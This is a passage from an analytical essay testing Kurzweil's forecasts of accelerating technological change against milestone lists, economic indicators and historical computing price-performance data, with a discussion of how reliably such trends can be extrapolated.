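The criteria for a milestone are also unclear. Modis's 2026 entry for AI includes "big data" and "social media", although social media had hundreds of millions of users by 2010. Someone who listed social media separately could report a milestone close to the 2008 date that Modis says passed without one. Someone could also fill the 2015 slot with the advances in neural networks during the 2010s. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, dates an event from when society began to feel its effects, and calls it major if at least two of his sources mention it. These rules are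 reasonable, but one of the sources is a list he compiled with a colleague, and another is a list of 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. A language model trained on other people's histories is hardly an independent source. A fair test would need judges and criteria chosen before the date of the forecast.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev turned the chart around. Instead of the time to the next event he plotted one divided by that time, which is the number of milestones per year. For the list Kurzweil had taken from Modis, the best fit was

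milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year).

This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029. It accounts for 99.9% of the variation across ten billion years, and Panov's list gives nearly the same curve, which becomes infinite in 2027. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential although his own chart shows a hyperbola.

The fit is less remarkable than it looks. In the example of the seven inventions, the gap is half the age, so the apparent rate is 2 divided by the number of years before the present. Korotayev's equation has the same form, except that here the rate becomes infinite in the year someone made the list. His dates of 2027 and 2029 fall a few decades after Modis and Panov made their lists, and Panov's own calculation gave 2004. Korotayev had "serious doubts" about how both men chose and dated their events, but he dropped them because the two curves agreed.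 Those doubts still apply if the curves agree because both men selected events in similar ways.

World population gives him better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population since the year 1 had followed a hyperbola that reaches infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. A curve of this kind matches estimates for the years 1000 to 1970 very closely. A common explanation is that more people produce more inventions, which allow the land to support more people. So there is good reason to think a feedback involving technology did speed up over many centuries.

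Population growth stopped following the hyperbola in the early 1970s, half a century before the predicted date, as families began to have fewer children. Korotayev therefore interprets the dates from the milestone lists as marking a turn toward slower change, and thinks the slowdown has already begun. This is an argument by analogy with population, since the equation itself contains no slowdown. Its strength depends on whether people remain the main source of inventions. If machines come to do the inventing, falling birth rates would not necessarily slow technological change.

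### Innovation per head and the economy

Other researchers have looked for acceleration without using the spacing of a few great events. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner compared the number of innovations with world population and argued that the rate of innovation per person had peaked in the nineteenth century. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* calls his exchange with Modis one of the main debates about the pace of technology.

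Huebner divides the number of innovations by world population, which grew from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to 6 billion in 2000, so the total number of innovations a year could have tripled while the number per person fell. The total is the better measure of how fast technology changes, because everyone can use an invention once it exists. But the rate per person is relevant to Kurzweil's explanation. If each generation's tools make people better at inventing, innovations per person should rise. A fall would suggest that good ideas were getting harder to find faster than the tools improved, provided that the count didn't miss many recent innovations.

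Nordhaus used economic statistics to test for an "economic singularity", his name for the accelerating growth his model produces when information technology easily replaces labor. In one simulation with a fixed workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. He looked for six signs of such a singularity in American data, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates some of them.

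| Sign | Nordhaus, data to about 2015 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
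| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Not yet tracked |

The productivity result matters most here, since faster technological progress should eventually raise productivity. Nordhaus found that productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and had been slow since 1970. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100. In his simulation, the economy grows by more than 20% a year beyond that point, which is his definition of the singularity.

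The Stanford researchers track 12 indicators, including energy use and interest rates. They rate two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong ratings need careful interpretation because both are for shares that were already rising, and the test compares current values with a trend held flat after 2010. A share that only continues its earlier rise can therefore be rated as strong evidence.

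Recent productivity figures are also disputed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) that American productivity rose by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, though he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, gives an estimate of about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. The tracker run by Brynjolfsson's lab shows no break in productivity growth.

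These tests have limits as evidence about technology. A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the tests use a small amount of short-term data and strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus tested whether computing was taking over the economy, which might not happen even if inventions were coming faster.

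### What the computing forecast needs

Kurzweil had narrowed his law to information technologies well before the 2024 book. Modis argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that trends in American GDP and other areas were already slowing. In a reply printed with the chapter, Kurzweil wrote that GDP and population "are not information technologies and have nothing to do with my thesis". This is a fair defense of a forecast about computing, but it means that general economic growth isn't evidence for the law either.

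The forecast of machine intelligence does not seem to depend on the claim that technological change as a whole accelerates. American productivity growth slowed after 1970, while computing kept getting rapidly cheaper, so computing could improve without everything else accelerating. Even if technology as a whole were accelerating, we could not infer from that how fast computing will improve, because no formula converts milestones per century into computation per dollar.

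Acceleration outside computing may come after machine intelligence rather than before it. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models in which machines do essentially all work, and find that fully automating production would by itself greatly raise the growth rate. If they are right, ordinary growth today is compatible with human-level machines arriving soon.

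A forecaster who drops the first premise loses Kurzweil's assurance that something will always replace a computing technology that reaches its limits. The extrapolation then rests mainly on the price record.

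## What computing has cost since 1850

The 49 machines in Kurzweil's price record run from the punched-card equipment of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of about 2000. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* lists the sources for the version of the chart in his 2005 book, which include a magazine article on chip design, an Army history of early computers and several chronologies from the web. These are probably good enough for a machine's speed and price, but the selection of machines is a bigger worry. Kurzweil describes them only as "famous", and someone else's choice of 49 famous machines might have produced a different curve.

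Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, assembled a much larger record. He found usable prices and speeds for 253 devices, starting with pencil and paper and ending with the personal computers of 2006. Over that span the price of a computation fell by a factor of 7 trillion after inflation. Speed rose about 2 trillion-fold, and an hour's wages came to buy 73 trillion times as much computation. (His abstract puts the range at 1.7 to 76 trillion, slightly wider than his table of results.)

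### How to compare a clerk with a computer

An adding machine and a personal computer do different jobs, so Nordhaus needed a common scale to compare them. His unit is a person working by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. Before the Second World War, nearly all commercial machines could only add, so he compares addition times for that period. In a test that the Burroughs company published in 1909, a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine, which makes the machine six times as powerful as the clerk on this measure.

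For computers from the 1940s to the mid-1970s, Nordhaus uses a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. It combines the length of the numbers a machine handles, its memory, its calculating time and the time it takes to move data in and out. For later machines he uses benchmarks, standard sets of programs run on many computers. The last, SPEC2000, includes chess, word processing, weather modeling and particle physics. He links each measure to the one before by rating machines against a common reference machine, so that a score from 2006 can be compared with the clerk's.

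Errors could build up along such a chain. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. Judged by this arithmetic alone, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, which is close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion.

The test covers only arithmetic, and performance on other tasks improved at different rates. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose by 62% a year on Nordhaus's index but by 52% on WorldBench, a magazine's test of personal computers (both are natural-log rates). Over the decade, this difference compounds to a factor of 2.7. An ideal index would weight each task by its economic importance, but nobody recorded what people used computers for or what each use was worth.

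The index also omits the cost and benefit of software and internet connections. It excludes the value of tasks that earlier machines couldn't do, so Nordhaus thinks he has, if anything, understated the fall in price. To calculate costs, he spreads the purchase price over a machine's life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and adds operating costs. The purchase price covers much besides computation. For example, an $809 Dell in late 2005 contained a $218 processor.

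### The break around 1944

Nordhaus used 235 of the devices to fit a separate trend to each period. The table converts his natural-log rates into the factor by which price-performance grew each year and the time it took to double.

| Period | Yearly fall in price (natural-log rate) | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | 1.01 | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.57 | 1.5 years |
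| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.53 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.44 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 1.24 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 2.10 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.84 | 1.1 years |

The best-fitting year for the break is 1944, though the data can't distinguish it from the years on either side. Before then, the trend is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. A simpler comparison of typical machines shows some progress, with computation in 1900–1939 costing about a fifth as much as by hand. Even so, the machines' advantage was limited. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four of five rounds.

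According to Kurzweil, price-performance doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, a gain of about 10,000-fold. Nordhaus's rates give a gain of about 12-fold over the same period, nearly all of it after 1945. Nordhaus's early data are poor. He collected figures on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considers only 12 reliable, and estimates of a single machine's performance can differ by a factor of three. But errors of that size can't explain a gap of nearly a thousandfold. Part of the gap may come from what each man counted as cost, since the purchase price of an adding machine leaves out the wages of the clerk who operates it. Kurzweil's choice of famous machines may also have favored ones that were ahead of their time.

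Kurzweil's and Nordhaus's totals for 1945 to 2006 are largely similar. Kurzweil's fitted curve rises by about 11.5 orders of magnitude, and Nordhaus's rates add up to about 12.5. But Kurzweil describes doubling times that shorten steadily, while Nordhaus finds that they lengthened for three decades and then dropped to about a year in the mid-1980s. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. If he is right, the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart comes largely from one jump in the 1940s and one in the 1980s, although choosing between the two shapes takes a statistical test.

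The amount of computing a dollar buys is harder to establish than its growth rate. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the vertical axis of a chart in Nordhaus's 2001 paper seems to be mislabeled, because it differs from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude. Such an error leaves every doubling time unchanged, but it would ruin an estimate of when $1,000 buys a given amount of computing.

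### Tuomi's challenge

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi, a former Nokia researcher, argued that computing had never followed a regular exponential path. He compared the popular versions of Moore's law with the data and found that the number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months during the 1970s but about every 54 months across the early Pentium families. The processors' speed, in instructions per second, doubled roughly every three years, with a pause of three and a half years after 1982.

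Tuomi also doubted that anyone could measure computing power properly. Clock speed is a poor guide because chips differ in how much they do per clock tick. Intel's 8088 took about 12 ticks to carry out one instruction, while the chips of 2002 could carry out three or more instructions per tick. Benchmarks are better, but manufacturers had learned to tune their software to the test programs, and the testers kept changing the programs in response. Tuomi concluded that there was no well-defined criterion by which computing power had grown exponentially. This goes too far, because although different benchmarks give different rates, Nordhaus's 52% and 62% a year are both very rapid growth.

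Tuomi's evidence on prices is more relevant to Kurzweil. It comes from economists who adjust computer prices for quality, for example by estimating how much buyers pay for extra memory or a faster processor. Most studies available around 1990 found that adjusted prices fell by 20 to 30% a year. For desktop computers, later studies found annual falls of 18% in 1976–1989, 34% in 1989–1994 and 41% in 1994–1999. Tuomi converted these figures into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months, and concluded that the evidence did not support the popular claim of an 18-month halving time.

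But his conversion is wrong. A price that falls by 41% a year halves in 16 months. Twenty-four months is how long a quantity growing by 41% a year takes to double. The correct halving times for the three periods are 42, 20 and 16 months, so the claim was false for most of the period but true, or even understated, for the late 1990s. The corrected figures also show the fall in prices accelerating, as Kurzweil said.

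Tuomi was right that the method makes a large difference. The economist Ariel Pakes estimated that personal computer prices fell by only about 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, a rate at which they halve every 45 months instead of every 16. Studies of this kind also price the whole computer, including its disk and screen. Nordhaus found that the price of computing power alone fell by 58% a year from 1990 to 2002, while two academic studies of personal computers in the 1990s had found annual declines of 37% and 38%. He attributes part of the difference to components that do no computing and get cheaper more slowly.

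Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003. He already had a good answer to the evidence on transistors and clock speeds, because his forecast relies on speed per dollar. That answer doesn't address the price studies, which measure what buyers get for their money.

In *The Pessimist*, the economist Arnold Kling inferred from Tuomi's article that the true doubling time might be closer to three years. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 bought 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000, and his estimate for the brain is 23 doublings higher. At three years each, those doublings would take until the late 2060s.

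### Prices since 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched computer processors' results on four SPEC benchmarks with the chips' prices at release. Two of the benchmarks measure how quickly a machine finishes one task, and the other two measure how many tasks it completes in a given time, which favors chips containing several processors. Coyle and Hampton also analyzed 470 graphics chips, which manufacturers designed for video games and AI researchers later adopted because they do many calculations at once.

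They state their rates as base-10 logarithms, so their reported decline of 19.5% a year for processors in 2000–2005 means that the cost fell by a factor of 10<sup>0.195</sup>, or 1.57, each year.

The research group Epoch AI has a more recent series for the specialized chips now used for most AI work. It covers 24 chips and weights each by what buyers spent on it each quarter from 2023 to 2025.

| Chips | Period | Source | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
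|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2000–2005 | Coyle and Hampton | 1.57 | 1.5 years |
| Processors | 2005–2015 | Coyle and Hampton | 1.23 | 3.4 years |
| Processors | 2015–2022 | Coyle and Hampton | 1.03 | 21 years |
| Graphics chips | 2006–2015 | Coyle and Hampton | 1.39 | 2.1 years |
| Graphics chips | 2015–2022 | Coyle and Hampton | 1.21 | 3.7 years |
| AI chips | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 1.49 | 1.7 years |

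The near-standstill in processors after 2015 is an average of very different results. The number of whole-number tasks completed per dollar still rose by about 12% a year. But for single tasks using floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions, the cost of computation rose by 15% a year. Without that benchmark, average growth would be about 9% a year instead of 3%. Results also differed in 2000–2005. Results on the two benchmarks that count completed tasks grew about 1.8-fold a year, close to Nordhaus's 1.84 for 1995–2006, while results on the two speed benchmarks grew much more slowly. The sample consists mainly of powerful servers, so it may not represent the computers most people buy.

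Every line slowed after 2015, but computing as a whole slowed less than processors did because buyers moved to graphics chips. The size of the difference depends on how much computing moved, which nobody has measured, so Coyle and Hampton tried three assumptions. If graphics chips did 5% of all computing by 2022, overall price-performance grew by about 4% a year from 2015. If they did half, it grew by 21% a year. If the mix of chips matched that of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, it grew by 15% a year.

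The 49% annual growth in the price-performance of AI chips was uneven. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, price-performance rose at only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest maker. Epoch AI gives a range of 36 to 66% a year for the trend, but twelve quarters with one big change of generation are weak evidence for any trend. A longer comparison supports the 49% figure. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives 37 times the performance per dollar that its P100 gave in 2016, which also works out to 49% a year.

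### Why the choice of chip, precision and price matters

Chips on sale at the same time differ widely in performance per dollar. In the spring of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 18 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H20, a less capable chip made for the Chinese market. A forecaster who plots the best chip each year will therefore get a much higher line than one who plots the average purchase. Older machines also differed widely. Nordhaus calculated that an IBM supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much per operation as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

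Part of Google's advantage comes from how Epoch AI prices the chips. Google made its chips mainly for its own use, so Epoch AI counts what Google paid its manufacturing partners. For Nvidia's chips, it counts what customers paid, which includes a large profit. If Nvidia cut its profit margin, measured price-performance would jump without any change in the technology. All the prices also exclude the memory, cooling and network connection that a working computer needs. Few programs reach the peak speeds on a chip's specification sheet.

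Precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, that a chip uses for each number. Scientific programs often need 32 or 64 bits, while neural networks can manage with 8 or even 4. A chip can do many more operations per second on shorter numbers. Epoch AI adjusts for this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, so that a switch to shorter numbers doesn't by itself count as progress. It calls the result "bit-operations". A count of plain operations would show a fourfold gain when buyers moved from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. If that move took three years, growth of 49% a year in bit-operations would appear as 137% a year in plain operations.

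Both ways of counting are legitimate, but which one is appropriate depends on the use. A scientist who needs 32 bits gains nothing from 4-bit arithmetic, while someone running a neural network that works equally well at 4 bits does get the fourfold gain. That gain can't be repeated many times, because a number needs at least one bit.

### Checking the 2001 curve

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil published the formula he had fitted to his 49 machines. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

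10<sup>6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11</sup>

where the 3.4 is his 20.40/6.00. In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11, so $1,000 buys 10<sup>−5</sup> calculations per second, or about one a day. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11, which gives 2.5 billion per second. The 3.4 means that the growth rate itself becomes 3.4 times as high over a century, so it doubles every 57 years.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
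|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 0.005 | 2.8 years |
| 1958 | 16 | 2.0 years |
| 2001 | 4.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 10.5 months |

The curve reaches Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, late in 2023, as he said it would. Actual prices did not fall that fast. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a newsletter essay, the data in Kurzweil's 2024 book fell two orders of magnitude short of 10<sup>16</sup> for 2023. He has since credited a Google machine with 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> for $1,000, which is about 80 times below the curve.

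Some writers have nonetheless found the trend intact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* accepted that it had held so far, citing a Kurzweil chart that ends in 2010. A post on the forum LessWrong, *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, added a 2023 graphics card, AMD's RX 7600, to Kurzweil's original plot and found that the trend had continued "essentially unabated". The card cost $269 and can do about 22 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> per $1,000. This is more than 100 times below the fitted curve. But the curve climbs 21 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2023, so a hundredfold shortfall is only about a tenth of the height of the logarithmic chart and is easy to overlook.

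A 32-bit comparison may be unfair to Kurzweil. He wrote that his figures from 2000 on assumed the simple calculations of neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's. Low-precision AI chips are roughly what he had in mind. At the end of 2025, each dollar spent on such chips bought an average of 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second. Multiplying by 1,000 and dividing by the number of bits gives the most that $1,000 could buy at each precision at the start of 2026, when the curve stood at 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

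| Precision | Operations per second for $1,000, at most | Shortfall from the curve | Year the curve passed this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2,500-fold | 2015 |
| 16-bit | 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1,300-fold | 2016 |
| 8-bit | 1.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 600-fold | 2017 |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 300-fold | 2018 |

The gaming card gives more 32-bit computation for the money than the average AI chip could, because AI chips are expensive and designed mainly for shorter numbers. The best value in Epoch AI's data, the TPU v6e at Google's own cost, would give 4.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second per $1,000 at 8 bits, still about 250 times below the curve. Inflation makes little difference. Kurzweil's $1,000 is worth nearly twice as much in 2025 dollars, but the table also leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer.

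The allowance for neural networks can't explain the shortfall either, because the gap widened even for conventional computing. Kurzweil said in 2001 that people were adding a million instructions per second per $1,000 every day. With a doubling time of one year, this implies a level of about 500 million instructions per second per $1,000, one-ninth of the value on his curve. By 2023, the gaming card was at about 1/130 of the curve's value.

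At low precision, the price-performance available to buyers at the start of 2026 was about eight years behind the curve. The lag is growing because the curve now doubles every ten and a half months, while the price-performance of AI chips doubles every twenty months.

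## How far a price trend can be extended

Kurzweil saw a steady upward bend in the price record, while Nordhaus saw sudden breaks. Anyone extending the trend has to choose a shape for it and needs to know how large the error is likely to be.

### The shape of the curve

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) compared several curve shapes on six data series. The series cover storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of them reach back to the nineteenth century, when punch cards and mechanical calculators were in use. The researchers kept only technologies that outperformed everything before them, so they did not need data on every machine.

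They fitted a flexible curve that includes the exponential as a special case:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))<sup>1/λ</sup>

Here y is performance, t is time, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and hyperbolic if it is negative. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so the researchers could reject a constant doubling time.

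This result concerns exponential growth in the strict sense. MIRI attributes part of Kurzweil's disagreement with Tuomi to a looser use of "exponential", since Kurzweil replied as if Tuomi had denied that computers had improved much.

A hyperbola must fail as a forecast before it reaches infinity, and the estimated dates for reaching infinity were too uncertain to be useful. Nagy and colleagues therefore also tried two curves that stay finite, Kurzweil's double exponential and a two-piece exponential. The two-piece exponential switches once from one constant doubling time to another, at whatever date fits best.

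A curve with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, can usually fit the data more closely, even if it is no closer to the truth. The researchers corrected for this with a standard score, the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better:

score = parameters × log(data points) − 2 × log(likelihood)

The likelihood measures how probable the observed data are if the curve is correct. In a series of 40 points, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 3.7 to the score, so it improves the score only if it makes the data more than 6.3 times as likely. The two-piece curve scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to rank the three curves.

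The fitted curves lay close together over the period covered by the data, but their extensions "diverge wildly". For example, suppose the doubling time fell from three years in 1930 to one year in 2000, roughly as Kurzweil reported for computing.

| Curve | Doubling time | Doublings, 1930–2000 | Doublings, 2000–2030 | Growth, 2000–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-piece exponential | 3 years until 1975, then 1 year | 40 | 30 | 10<sup>9</sup> |
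| Double exponential | shrinks by a fixed percentage each year | 42 | 38 | 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Hyperbola | shrinks by a fixed amount each year | 38 | 68 | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

Over the first 70 years, the curves differ by at most four doublings out of about forty. Over the next 30 years, they differ by 38 doublings, a factor of about 300 billion, and the hyperbola becomes infinite in 2035. Forecasters can test the curves only against data from years when they nearly coincide, so even an excellent fit doesn't show which curve to extend.

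The data can't settle the shape of the trend, and the theory of innovation that Nagy and colleagues sketched can't settle it without data. In their theory, an innovation arrives when the last of its many requirements is ready. With some further assumptions about cost, the model can produce hyperbolic, exponential or slower growth, depending on how the waiting times vary.

Prices since 2000 match none of the three curves in the table, because doubling times have lengthened instead of shrinking or staying at one year. The researchers had warned that their curves might not predict the future. They expected the two-piece curve to predict badly, because a trend that has changed once can change again.

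### How large the errors are

Another approach is to see how well simple extrapolation has worked before. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for many technologies at once. They first changed the usual method, which is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price by regression:

log price = starting level + μ × t + error

In this model each year's error is temporary, and the price soon returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

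log price this year = log price last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and the volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks. In the random walk, the effect of a shock is permanent. Suppose a shortage doubles the price of memory chips. Under the regression model, the price should soon fall back to the old line, while under the random walk it resumes its usual decline from the doubled level. Estimating the drift requires only the first and last prices in the record, because the drift is the total change divided by the number of years.

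Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the six latest prices available at the time and forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the random walk implies, provided that 63% of each shock was repeated in the following year. Without this carry-over, the predicted squared errors were only about half the real ones. In the longest forecasts, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

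Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies makes extrapolation look somewhat safer than it is. They used each technology's complete record to decide whether it had improved, and so left out nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster with only part of the record would not have known which technologies to leave out.

If shocks are independent, the expected squared error in the log price is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

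for a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes. The first term, τ, comes from new shocks piling up. The second, τ²/m, comes from the error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead one looks. With a long record, the carry-over makes the total about 1.85 times as large.

For transistors, K is 0.24, and the record contains 37 yearly changes. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the terms add up to 20 + 400/37 = 30.8. Multiplying by 1.85 and by 0.24² gives 3.3, and the square root is 1.8. This error is in the logarithm of the price, so the forecast price would typically be off by a factor of e<sup>1.8</sup>, or about six, in either direction. The log price fell by 0.50 a year (the drift), and dividing 1.8 by this gives an error of 3.6 years in the date at which transistors reach a given price. The table gives the same calculation for DRAM, the main working memory of computers,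 and for hard disks.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log price | Volatility (K) | Yearly changes (m) | Expected fall in price over 20 years | Typical error in price | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 22,000-fold | 6-fold | 3.6 years |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.38 | 36 | 8,100-fold | 18-fold | 6.4 years |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 19 | 110,000-fold | 16-fold | 4.8 years |

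These margins are standard deviations, so about one forecast in three would miss by more. For 95% confidence, they would be about twice as wide, or seven years either way for transistors and thirteen for DRAM.

When progress is faster, a given error in price corresponds to fewer years, which makes forecast dates more reliable. But Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster progress were also more volatile, which offsets part of this advantage. On their fitted line, the volatility K is 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall. For a technology improving as fast as transistors, this gives a K of 0.40 and a typical error of six years, though transistors themselves were steadier than the line predicts. A technology improving a tenth as fast would have a typical error of about nine years.

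The length of the record matters more. Epoch AI's series for AI chips covers only three years. If AI chip prices follow their trend as steadily as transistor prices did, extending that series by twenty years gives a typical error of about 40-fold in price, or nine years in the date a given price is reached, at the series' own growth rate. Most of that error comes from the τ²/m term.

About a factor of seven in the 80-fold shortfall from Kurzweil's 2001 curve came from his assumption that growth would keep speeding up. Had he assumed that growth would continue at its 2001 rate, his forecast for 2023 would have been about seven times lower and the shortfall only about twelvefold. By the figures above, a twelvefold error after 22 years is ordinary for a technology as volatile as DRAM and only moderately large for one like transistors.

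All these margins assume that the drift stays the same, which is doubtful over long periods because growth rates changed in the six long series. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant exponential may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

### Time or production

An extrapolation by date treats progress as something that comes with the passing years. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft costs in 1936, related cost to production instead. According to Wright's law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles:

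log cost = constant + ω × log(cumulative production)

For transistors, ω is about −0.85, so each doubling of the total cuts the cost by about 44%. A common explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies by forecasting from past dates. It used "Moore's law" broadly, for any cost that falls exponentially with time. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two laws again on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, even with the advantage of using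 actual future production figures.

The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. In Lafond and colleagues' transistor data, the log of cost fell by 0.50 a year while the log of cumulative production rose by 0.58. Dividing the first change by the second gives −0.86, almost exactly the ω they estimated directly. When production grows this smoothly, each year brings about the same number of doublings, so both laws fit.

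Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if production stopped growing. If the yearly output of transistors had leveled off for 20 years, the total ever made would have grown about 17-fold, and Wright's law would predict about an 11-fold fall in cost. Moore's law would still predict a 22,000-fold fall. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to decide which law is right. Causation may also run the other way, since lower prices lead people to buy more. But if cumulative production causes even part of the fall in cost, anyone who extends a computing trend by date is also assuming that production will keep growing as it did.

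### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis objects to exponential extrapolation altogether. "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves", runs a heading in his 2012 chapter, and he has a point, since nothing physical can grow forever. What a forecaster needs to know is how far away the ceiling is. On a logistic curve

S-curve = exponential × (1 − p)

where p is the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the S-curve is 1% below the exponential it started out as. At 13% the gap is 13% (or 15%, measured from the S-curve), and Modis thinks most people would notice it by then. A trend that still looks exponential could therefore be within a factor of about seven of its ceiling.

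In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis argues that any trend that looks explosive today has only seven to ten times its present size left to grow. He reasons that a process below a tenth of its final size can't seriously affect society, just as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's height can still be eaten by rabbits. This doesn't follow, because a technology's effect depends on how much of it there is, not on what fraction that is of some later maximum. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow by less than a factor of eight before leveling off. It would have grown about 45-fold in eleven years at the rate Our World in Data still reported in 2023, a doubling every two years.

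The gap between the curves is also harder to see than he suggests. A 15% gap is visible only in data accurate to about 15%, but estimates of an early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three. The S-curve falls to half the value of the exponential only when it is halfway to its ceiling, when only one doubling is left. A forecaster with many data points might detect the slowdown sooner, but not from the early part of the curve, where p is close to zero whether the ceiling is a hundred times higher or a billion times higher.

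Modis's own work on world population illustrates the problem. He fitted one S-curve to the years 1900 to 2009 and put the 1850 population of 1.2 billion at 8% of the ceiling, which implies a ceiling of about 15 billion. A second S-curve, fitted to the years 0 to 2000, has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion. He gives an uncertainty of up to 75% for the second figure, but the two ceilings differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

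Kurzweil replies that a new paradigm takes over when an old one levels off. Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another, but expects a slow period between them. He also thinks the whole sequence follows a larger S-curve. For instance, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and the total still leveled off.

Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative American oil production about as well as an S-curve from 1859 to 1951, but ran too high after that. Fracking later pushed yearly output above its 1970 peak, so a forecast based on the S-curve would eventually have been wrong too.

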